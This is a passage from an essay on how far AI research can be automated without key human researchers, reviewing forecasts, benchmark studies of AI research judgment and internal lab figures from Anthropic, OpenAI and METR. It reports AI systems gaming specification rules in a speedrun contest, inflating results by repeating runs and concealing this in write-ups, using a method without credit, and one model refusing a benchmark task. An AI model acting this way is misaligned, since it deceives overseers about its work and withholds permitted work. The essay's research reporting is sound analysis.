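Jerry Tworek described this division of labour from experience in an August 2026 interview. He spent seven years at OpenAI, where he was a vice president of research and worked on the o1 and o3 reasoning models. He now runs Core Automation, a start-up whose goal is to be the world's most automated AI laboratory. 许 reports in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, a Wallstreetcn article, that people at Core Automation still supply most of the insights and choose the direction, while agents make the execution as simple as possible. Tworek says that shortening an experiment from a month to a day would make it 30 times as fast.

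Tworek thinks agents follow clear instructions very well but are not very good at open-ended exploration. Their ideas can be creative but are usually poor, and no model yet understands the technology as deeply as a person who has worked on it for ten years. He roughly estimates that human researchers will remain important to AI discoveries for at least two more years, though the article's headline omits "at least".

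Tworek also has a commercial reason to believe that ideas matter. He calls it a losing game for a new company to train Transformers as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and he thinks the Transformer now holds back progress. Core Automation is looking for a different design. A small company has a chance with this approach only if choosing a good direction can make up for having fewer chips. His description of what agents do badly is more convincing, because he is trying to automate as much of the research as he can and would benefit if agents did those things well.

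Kokotajlo and Lifland expected an even shorter interval. They forecast that people working without AI would need about four years to get from an AI that matches the best coders to one that matches the best researchers, unless the first AI already matched both. With AI speeding up the work, they expected this to take about four months. Forecasters at another group, FutureSearch, gave a median between six and seven months. Lifland's later estimates are slower. In the interview with Filan, Lifland gave a median of about 1.25 years between the full automation of coding and AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

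These intervals limit the harm from losing someone with exceptional taste. A departure that halves a program's rate of progress sets it back two months if an AI system fills the gap after four months, and a year if that takes two years. The forecasts rest largely on judgment. Lifland says hardly anyone has publicly studied how fast AI improves at research taste, although this rate is one of the most important numbers in the model.

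### Whether progress needs exceptional judgment

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's account of its own research, reply that most AI progress is incremental. Ideas that change the field, such as the Transformer, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI systems already do this kind of work well, so a program could keep improving for a long time without anyone of exceptional taste.

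Incremental work still involves choices, because a program that can test 100 small improvements has to choose them from thousands. Choosing badly wastes just as much compute as it does with larger ideas, but researchers see the results of small experiments sooner, so a successor or an AI system has more chances to learn. Suppose 80 per cent of a program's progress comes from small improvements that a successor would choose as well as the departing lead. The other 20 per cent comes from rare large bets, and the lead was three times as good at those. The program would then lose about 13 per cent of its progress when the lead left, compared with 67 per cent if the lead had been three times as good at everything.

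Favaro and Clark concede that the judgment separating a competent researcher from a great one might not come from training larger models on more data. In that case the 13 per cent could last for years.

Another reply is that scientists have often made the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases and argued that inventions become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists. If the knowledge needed for the next important idea in AI already exists, a program that loses the person who would have had that idea may only have to wait for someone else to have it.

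The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 multiple discoveries with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three, and the rest had more. If independent discoverers turn up at random, following a Poisson distribution, the ratio of 51 to 179 implies an average of about 0.85 discoverers for each possible discovery. When one person makes a discovery, the chance that someone else will make it too is then about 57 per cent. This figure is only illustrative, since historians miss some cases and often disagree about whether two people discovered the same thing.

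This reply is more reassuring for the field than for any one program, because the second discoverer may work for a competitor. The second discovery may also come years after the first. AI companies compete on a timescale of months, so an idea that was bound to appear within five years could still decide which of them leads.

Merton also used these cases to explain what makes a great scientist. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, and that about thirty other scientists had, between them, made the same ones. Someone else could have made any one of these discoveries, but replacing Kelvin would have required many people. A research director may be similar, in that colleagues might have made each of the director's best decisions, but no one colleague would have made them all.

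### Whether AI systems and rivals can acquire it

AI systems may also be able to learn research taste. Favaro and Clark suggest that models could lack it for a while and then gain it, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. Kokotajlo and Lifland propose two training tasks. A model could predict the result of an experiment before it runs, or a model whose training data ended six months ago could pick the most promising breakthroughs of the six months since. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that reliable answers for such tasks are hard to find.

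An AI system has an advantage over a research lead because it can learn from everyone's experiments. A lead might follow 300 a year, while a model could train on the records of 100,000. Even if the model learned only a hundredth as much from each, it would gain as much in a year as the lead would from 1,000 experiments. But a program may do only ten very large runs a year. If the lead follows them all, the model would learn only a hundredth as much from them as the lead does. The model's judgment could therefore improve quickly on small experiments and slowly on the most expensive decisions.

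A program can't easily make up for poor judgment about which ideas to propose by producing more proposals and keeping the best. If the quality of proposals follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase adds less than the last, even if the program always recognises the best proposal. Better judgment would shift the whole curve upward.

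Programs can also benefit from other people's taste by imitating their successes. If one program runs 100 experiments to find nine good ideas and then publishes or leaks them, a rival needs only nine experiments to check them. Sometimes a rival learns a lot just from knowing that something works. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained the model to reason. In January 2025 the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot released reasoning models and published their methods, which relied on reinforcement learning. The two companies may already have been working on similar ideas, but o1 had shown that the approach was worth a large investment.

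Imitation reduces a program's dependence on its own researchers most when the program is behind. The leading program has fewer successes to copy, so it has to make more good choices of its own. If it loses the people who make those choices, it may lose its lead and then keep pace by copying its competitors. Imitation helps less when competitors use their best ideas only internally, because outsiders then have little to copy.

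### Judgment and authority

Some leaders matter more for their authority than for their taste. Tworek's account of OpenAI's reasoning models shows how the two work together. In early 2019, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the staff that the company should train a large generative model on all the data it could get and then improve it with reinforcement learning. The direction was clear early, but attempts to follow it brought no large gains for a long time.

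When a model finally showed a faint sign that the method might work, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Tworek that GPUs were available and asked him to see whether the team could scale it up. According to Tworek, research teams often need chips to produce the results that would get them chips. The decision also excited the team, which worked about three times as hard. The team eventually produced o1 and o3 by scaling up reinforcement learning enormously.

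The leader needed taste to recognise that an early, weak result deserved the chips. An AI system with equally good judgment could have made the same recommendation, but someone would still have had to take the chips from other teams and persuade them to accept the loss. If managers had trusted their own instincts over the system's advice, it would have changed nothing. Better AI judgment can therefore replace a leader's taste while leaving the program dependent on the leader's authority.

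Automation could reduce the need for that authority. Tworek says that proposed replacements for the Transformer often did not get a fair trial because the code was hard to write and larger tests needed a lot of compute and staff. If agents write the code, a junior researcher can collect evidence from small tests before asking for help, and has less need of a powerful supporter. As agents replace staff, a leader also has fewer people to persuade. But large tests still need chips, and whoever allocates them decides how much work a growing number of agents can do.

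If AI forecasts have been accurate for several years, a new director can use them to justify an unpopular decision. Staff loyalty to the previous director is harder to transfer. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft, although his job was not to choose their experiments. An AI system with perfect research judgment would not have given them a reason to stay.

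## Tests of AI research judgment against human researchers

An AI system can stand in for a departing research lead only if it makes research choices about as well as the lead did. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by comparing AI systems' choices with those of human researchers. The tests range from choosing between two ideas, which takes people a few minutes, to answering a research question that people had worked on for months.

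### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built an early test from conference papers. Each question describes two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and asks which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs of methods and let it look up earlier papers. It was right on 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs. Leading models without this extra training did no better than guessing.

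For the human comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs on topics they knew, with five people judging each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), and the trained model was right on 29 (64.4 per cent). When Wen and colleagues counted only the best-performing researcher on each topic, the human score rose to 60 per cent, but they picked those researchers after seeing the results. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the highest scorer would get about 69 per cent right on average, so a score of 60 per cent is no evidence of skill.

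The model therefore beat people who had shown no ability at this task. They read summaries and spent about nine minutes on each pair, whereas a research lead can ask for a small trial or remember that a similar idea failed last year. Published papers also leave out most failed ideas, and avoiding those is a large part of a lead's job. Wen and colleagues did test the model on unpublished ideas that researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out. It was right on 21 of 33 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

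A later study suggests that this skill doesn't require a large model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings of AI methods. After training on most of them, a small model picked the better idea 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5, which had no such training. The paper reports no human score for comparison. Both studies improved a model's choices by training it on the results of past research. An AI company has far more of these results than it publishes, including its failures.

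Models did worse when the standard was expert opinion. In a study by Baig and colleagues, safety researchers rarely agreed about proposals before discussing them. The study's benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals on which people felt confident after discussion. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time. A reader of the study's online summary objected that the people could talk and revise their scores while the models could not, and that human agreement beat chance only after discussion. A reply conceded both points. The benchmark also can't show whether a model judges better than people do, because it counts every disagreement with them as an error.

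### Choosing the next step

Anthropic built a test from its own researchers' work. It examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 in which the researcher took a detour that sent the session off course for a while. Anthropic gave several Claude models only the work before the detour and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

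Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human researcher 51 per cent of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

The results differ so much because Anthropic chose the moments by how good the human decision was. Suppose two advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Among the cases the first adviser got wrong, the second does better in 70 per cent and never does worse. Among the cases the first got right, the second does worse in 30 per cent and never does better. Either selection makes one adviser look better than the other, even though they are equally good.

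A program needs to know how the model would do across all of a researcher's decisions. Suppose one decision in five is a detour and the rest are strong moves. If Mythos Preview wins 64 per cent of the time on detours and 20 per cent on strong moves, it would beat the researcher on 29 per cent of all decisions. It would win half only if the researcher took a detour 68 per cent of the time. Many real decisions are neither very good nor very bad, and Anthropic gives no figures for those. It also warns that the 129 moments are not a like-for-like comparison.

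A model that loses most of these comparisons can still be a useful adviser, because the researcher can ignore it. It could flag some unproductive directions without interfering with the researcher's strong choices. This makes the researcher more productive but not replaceable, because the program would no longer have someone to make those choices if the researcher left.

The increase from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either figure alone, because both models faced moments selected in the same way. With only 129 moments, though, each figure could be off by about 8 points either way. The judge was also a Claude model and may have favoured suggestions that resembled its own. In one respect this is the most relevant of the tests, because its participants were doing real research at a frontier company, but Anthropic does not report how senior they were.

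### Choosing experiments on a fixed budget

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested a longer series of choices. They wrote eight AI research tasks, which they keep secret so that no model can train on them. In an example task that is not one of the eight, the goal is to select, from a large pool of unfiltered web text in nine languages, the tenth that will best train a small language model. The person or model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code and runs the experiments for both humans and models, so programming skill makes no difference. Each attempt can use one Nvidia H100, an advanced chip, for 40 hours.

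Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and measured how much computing time a model needed to match the best expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that expert. For example, if the expert took all 40 hours to reach a certain score, the model would reach it in about 17. Its lead in final score was smaller. It averaged 1.14 on a scale where a simple solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

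| Who chose the experiments | Computing efficiency | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Efficiency varies more than the final score because progress on such tasks slows down. A model may match the expert after 17 hours and then find only small improvements in the remaining 23. Efficiency matters most to a program with many projects waiting for the same chips, since finishing one sooner lets it start the next. The final score matters more to a program that has one important problem and can use all the time available.

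The efficiency figure is imprecise because there were only eight tasks, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 also refused to do one of the tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data. The model's efficiency on the other seven tasks was 2.25, but a program that relied on such a model would still need someone to do the work it refused.

The experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. They spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. They earned an average of $119 an hour, equivalent to about $238,000 for a 2,000-hour year. Companies compete for their key researchers on very different terms. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $62.5 million a year,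 about 260 times the experts' annual equivalent, though pay is a poor measure of judgment.

A key researcher would also lose much of their advantage in this test, because participants could not draw on years of a company's unpublished results and did not have to decide whether a gain on one chip would hold on ten thousand. The experts are better seen as capable specialists. If they choose about as well as the median researcher at a frontier company, Opus 5.5 is between that median and the company's best researcher. The AI Futures Project estimates that the best researcher's taste is 3.7 to 4 times the median. The experts may well be above the median, since the baseline uses only the best attempt on each task.

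People still had some advantages. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time, and it seldom dropped an idea halfway. A research lead constantly has to make these decisions about when to trust a result and when to stop.

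A program may be able to improve a model's choices by giving it more computing power for thinking, an option it doesn't have with a human research director. Jaffe and Sherburn required Claude Opus 5.0 to keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had ended. It searched the literature more widely, wrote down numerical predictions and set conditions for stopping a run. Its efficiency rose by 38 per cent and its cost by 53 per cent, although the margin of error for the efficiency gain includes zero.

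### Running a project towards a set goal

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents ran a whole safety research project. They had to find out how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The strong model learns from the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong, and the researchers measure how much of its ability it shows anyway:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

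The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If these were 60 and 80 per cent, recovering half the gap would mean a score of 70 per cent.

The agents recovered 97 per cent of the gap, compared with about 23 per cent for two human researchers working for roughly a week. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and worked in parallel, sharing their findings. They worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 in computing power. If each researcher worked a 40-hour week, the agents had ten times as many hours, so the result doesn't show that they would make better choices than humans given the same number of hours. This may not matter for a program that has lost two researchers, because it can run as many agents as the project needs.

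However, people chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents had found what raised the score in a small experiment, but someone still had to check whether the score measured what the company cared about. A research lead makes the same judgment when deciding whether an idea deserves a large training run, where a mistake costs far more than $18,000.

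Agents can also beat strong human work when the goal is clear and feedback is quick. The post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes how current models did at CIFAR speedrun, a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Fable found a technique that cut the best existing time from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found no improvement. But Fable also exploited loopholes in the rules, sometimes knowingly, and people had to regrade extensively to find out which gains were real.

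### Inventing a method

Epoch AI set a goal that was harder to reach with small adjustments alone. Its researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new technique for improving a language model after its main training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither AI system had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI system had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

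On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, though Sol apparently copied methods it already had access to. The method also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both systems also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model, but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its own repeats in its write-up. A research lead who relied on these reports might have moved chips to a method that did nothing, so a program that used such agents would still need people who could spot the problem.

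Epoch's comparison may exaggerate the gap between AI and people, for the same reason that Anthropic's 127 strong moments do. Epoch chose a technique that had worked, and didn't test how many other human teams would find something as good in the same 3,000 hours. If only one team in ten would have, a typical team might also have ended up far below 100 per cent. But rare successes are part of what makes a key researcher valuable, so a program would also want to know whether AI can produce them, and a test with one technique is too small to show that.

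While Epoch was finishing its write-up, companies released newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but these also fell short of the original method. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score with a partial version of SDPO, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and abandoned it after several failed experiments. A good research lead might have recognised that the idea was sound and the implementation was at fault.

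### Answering an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) let the agents decide what would count as a good answer. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One asked how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked how to detect when new data in a table no longer resemble the data a model expects. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

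The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had read the literature, repaired faulty machines, run hundreds of experiments and written up the results without human help on the engineering. They had also started with ideas much like the original researchers' first ideas.

The agents went wrong in deciding what to do with those ideas. They tested the ideas on small data sets they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped any that failed. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring different approaches but settled on one after five. The other agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data. When these failed, it concluded that no such signal would help, an inference one reviewer called "a huge leap".

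Neither agent changed course when criticized. Kirgis and colleagues had given them AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewers had listed the serious faults alongside many trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. A senior researcher might have told the agents to throw away the data and start again.

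Two papers are a very small sample, but a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers, so they may have been harsher than usual. They also compared six days of work with a project that had taken people months, but more time might not have helped, because the agents did not use all the time they had. Kirgis and colleagues also chose questions behind high-quality papers, so the human standard was higher than it would be for a typical project.

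### Choosing within a problem and choosing the problem

On TasteVal, Claude Opus 4.8 matched the final results of the best human experts, with a score of 1.01 and an efficiency of 0.84, but in the open-ended projects it produced two papers that experts rejected. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.92 of the experts' final score on TasteVal, but only 15 per cent of the human method's gain in Epoch's test. Because each model's results differed this much between tests, a difference in general ability between models can't explain them. The models did well when someone had supplied a problem and a reliable score, and badly when they had to judge for themselves which evidence was good enough.

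Jaffe and Sherburn found more direct evidence for this. On four of their tasks, they hid the scoring method and the data that models normally use to check their progress. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The human experts never attempted the harder version and might have lost efficiency too. Hiding the score recreates only part of the difficulty of real research, because the model is still given a problem that someone else thought worth solving.

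TasteVal did not require humans or models to invent much. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI system to classify 540 of the models' submissions and found that every component already existed in the literature. They found no new components in the human submissions either. Most of the experts' entries combined published techniques, and only 8 per cent changed one substantially. The test therefore shows that models can be as good as specialists at this kind of work, but it does not measure the exceptional ideas that companies hope for when they hire a famous researcher.

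Very few tests require AI to choose the research problem. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature as of 2025 and asked them to propose new work in four areas. *IdeaTaste* compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human research communities, both in the ideas they proposed and in the earlier work they cited. But the benchmark favors proposals that resemble what researchers did next, so a brilliant idea that nobody had in 2026 would score badly, while a fashionable but unproductive one could score well.

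Epoch has also tested AI on its staff's regular tasks, which range from graphic design to planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65 per cent of Epoch's requirements on average. That average doesn't show how well the models planned research. Properly testing how well they choose research problems would take years, because a program would have to pursue both the human's and the model's choices and compare the results.

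Chan and colleagues cite cases in which AI has beaten experts at predicting which ideas will work, choosing next steps and solving a safety research problem. People had already set the goal in all of these cases, so the results support the claim that AI can replace much of a researcher's judgment within a project. A program would still depend on the people who decide which projects to start and whether the results mean anything, unless it had enough people who could make those decisions.

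### How fast the gap is closing

On TasteVal, the best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled every 3 months. At that rate, a model could go from 2.3 to 3.7 times the experts' efficiency in about two months. Final scores, by contrast, have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear sign of acceleration.

Models are improving more slowly at predicting experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave them 1,173 experiments from the test and asked what score each would produce. Random variation between runs limits how accurate any forecast can be. Models have closed half the gap between the accuracy of a crude forecast, which assumes the next score will be the same as the last one, and that limit. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90 per cent of the gap by October 2030.

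No comparable trend exists for choosing problems or for open-ended research. Epoch's test and the two conference projects each cover a single period, and the newer models in Epoch's test had probably seen the answer. When Jaffe and Sherburn use their results to forecast AI progress, they assume that models will get better at choosing problems as fast as at choosing experiments. They acknowledge that their forecasts are upper bounds if models improve more slowly at choosing problems.

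The difference between these rates affects how long the loss of a key researcher would slow a program. Sol's 15 per cent would have to double about 2.7 times to reach 100 per cent, which would take about 8 months if it doubled every 3 months and about 40 months if it doubled every 14.6 months. Suppose a researcher's departure slows a program by 10 per cent until AI can fill the gap, and no colleague can do so sooner. The program would lose less than a month of progress at the faster rate and about four months at the slower one.

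## Who directs the work inside AI companies, and whose refusal still matters

Tests compare how people and AI systems do on the same problem, but inside AI companies the two work together. The companies' own records are the best available evidence of who directs that work, and Anthropic and OpenAI both published such records in 2026.

### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

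Claude's share of the code is weak evidence of who directs the work. For example, Claude might write all the code for a test of a new data mix, even though a research lead decided to run the test.

The automation index that Anthropic published in September covers more than code. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 nested categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model rated the result on the scale from AL0 to AL5.

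By August 2026, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work Anthropic measured, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading is the level just below full autonomy, so a person still supervised. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, and did none of it with full autonomy. Anthropic will publish these measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

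The index depends heavily on Claude's opinion of its own contribution. If Claude is consistently too generous, the true share could be well below 26 per cent, although generosity alone would be hard pressed to explain such a steep rise. The index also starts from written records, so it can miss a spoken decision to stop a project, and a program is most likely to need a particular person for that kind of decision.

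Anthropic's staff describe a similar division of labour. One employee said that people have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. In the company's study of weak models supervising strong ones, people's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

### What OpenAI's logs record

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday comes from its internal logs. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the figure measures how long agents run and doesn't count discoveries or successful experiments. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) adds in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* that an agent can work all day and night. An agent that runs for 24 hours contributes three eight-hour workdays, so one constantly running agent per researcher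 would account for nearly the whole figure.

The logs show that planning makes up a minimal share of the agents' output and that people still have to step in on many of the longer tasks. According to OpenAI, people also choose what the company works on, pick which ideas and findings to follow up, and make the final decision on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. But a count of interventions doesn't show whether only one person could have made them. Any colleague can help an agent that has stopped because it needs a password, but perhaps only the research lead would notice that an agent is about to spend a week on a flawed experiment.

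OpenAI published newer figures in November. Agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model.

Like research directors, some engineers may do work that AI cannot yet take over. An engineer who writes inference code affects how many agents the company can run. If better code lets the same chips serve 10 per cent more agents, the company gains the equivalent of 10 per cent more automated researchers. A program with only two such engineers could depend on them as much as on its head of research.

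Researchers also differ widely in how much they use agents. Udinmwen reports that some now spend as much as $23,000 a day on computing for their coding agents, while the median in August was a little over $600. If the heaviest users left, a large amount of agent work would suddenly have no one directing it. But the company could reassign their agents to colleagues the same day, so the loss would depend on whether those colleagues could direct them equally well.

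### METR's view from inside Anthropic

Neither company's usage figures show how much faster its models are improving. METR tried to estimate this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed around fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use those models.

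METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
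| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of most of the METR team, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The benchmarks also consist mainly of tasks with clear answers, where AI systems have improved most.

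METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If Anthropic's pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI contributed 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the company's speed-up comes from AI. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that one researcher told METR people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. If so, people still matter a great deal at Anthropic, but hiring many researchers could speed up a program even if none of them is hard to replace.

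In informal polls on Slack, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, partly because its sample was small and people have trouble judging how much AI helps them.

If the answers were accurate, Amdahl's law would give a rough estimate of how much of the work AI has not yet sped up. If staff work became 12 times as fast but overall progress only 1.6 times as fast, then about 59 per cent of the original time went to things that did not speed up. That time could be training runs, in which case losing a researcher would matter little. But if the employees were thinking only about coding when they answered, some of it could be decisions that a few senior people still make at their old speed, and losing one of them could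 matter a lot.

METR saw evidence about such bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the details. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR publicly concluded that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. An accelerating company can still depend more and more on a few people's judgment, and so be vulnerable to losing them. In the 100-day project, AI made the program about five times as fast but also more dependent on the people who set its direction.

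### How a company could measure its dependence

A company could measure its dependence on key researchers the way economists measured the effect of scientists' deaths, by comparing projects that lost someone with similar projects that lost nobody. Absences for illness or parental leave would be more useful for this than resignations.

A company would need to study many departures to measure how much they slow its projects. Suppose a project's progress varies randomly by about 30 per cent from month to month, and the company compares the six months before each departure with the six months after, using one similar project as a control. It would need about 47 departures for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average slowdown of 10 per cent. ByteDance's Seed division lost nearly 70 core technical staff in 2025, so it may have had enough. But a company would need about 190 departures to detect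 a 10-percentage-point difference in slowdown between highly automated projects and the rest.

An average could also hide the one person whose departure would halve a program's progress. To find such people, the company could have a research lead stay out of all decisions for a month while a deputy and an AI system made them. The lead would privately write down their own choices. If the two sets of decisions led to equally good results, the company could probably manage without the lead for at least a month. This would be too short to test decisions about large training runs, whose results can take three months to arrive.

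AI companies already have most of the records they would need for such a study. They may not want to publish the results, since competitors could use them to recruit the people whose departure would hurt most.

### When people expect full automation

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028, so it may still need people to direct the research even if it succeeds. But in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help, would happen by the end of 2028.

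Others expect it sooner. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. However, many curves fit the two figures in Anthropic's index. If Claude led 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August, a straight line reaches 90 per cent in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve reaches it in February 2027. Neither calculation shows whether the last 10 per cent, which may contain the most important decisions, will take as long as the rest.

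Researchers disagree about the pace. Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for a study published in 2026. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier companies, who know more about current systems but may be more inclined to believe in their employers' plans. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of the best coding and research systems for internal use.

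### Refusal as a check on a program's leaders

When a program depends on its staff, their departure slows it, but they also have some control over what it does. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and some resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew its contract, but the Pentagon continued the work with other companies. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff's threat to leave helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman.

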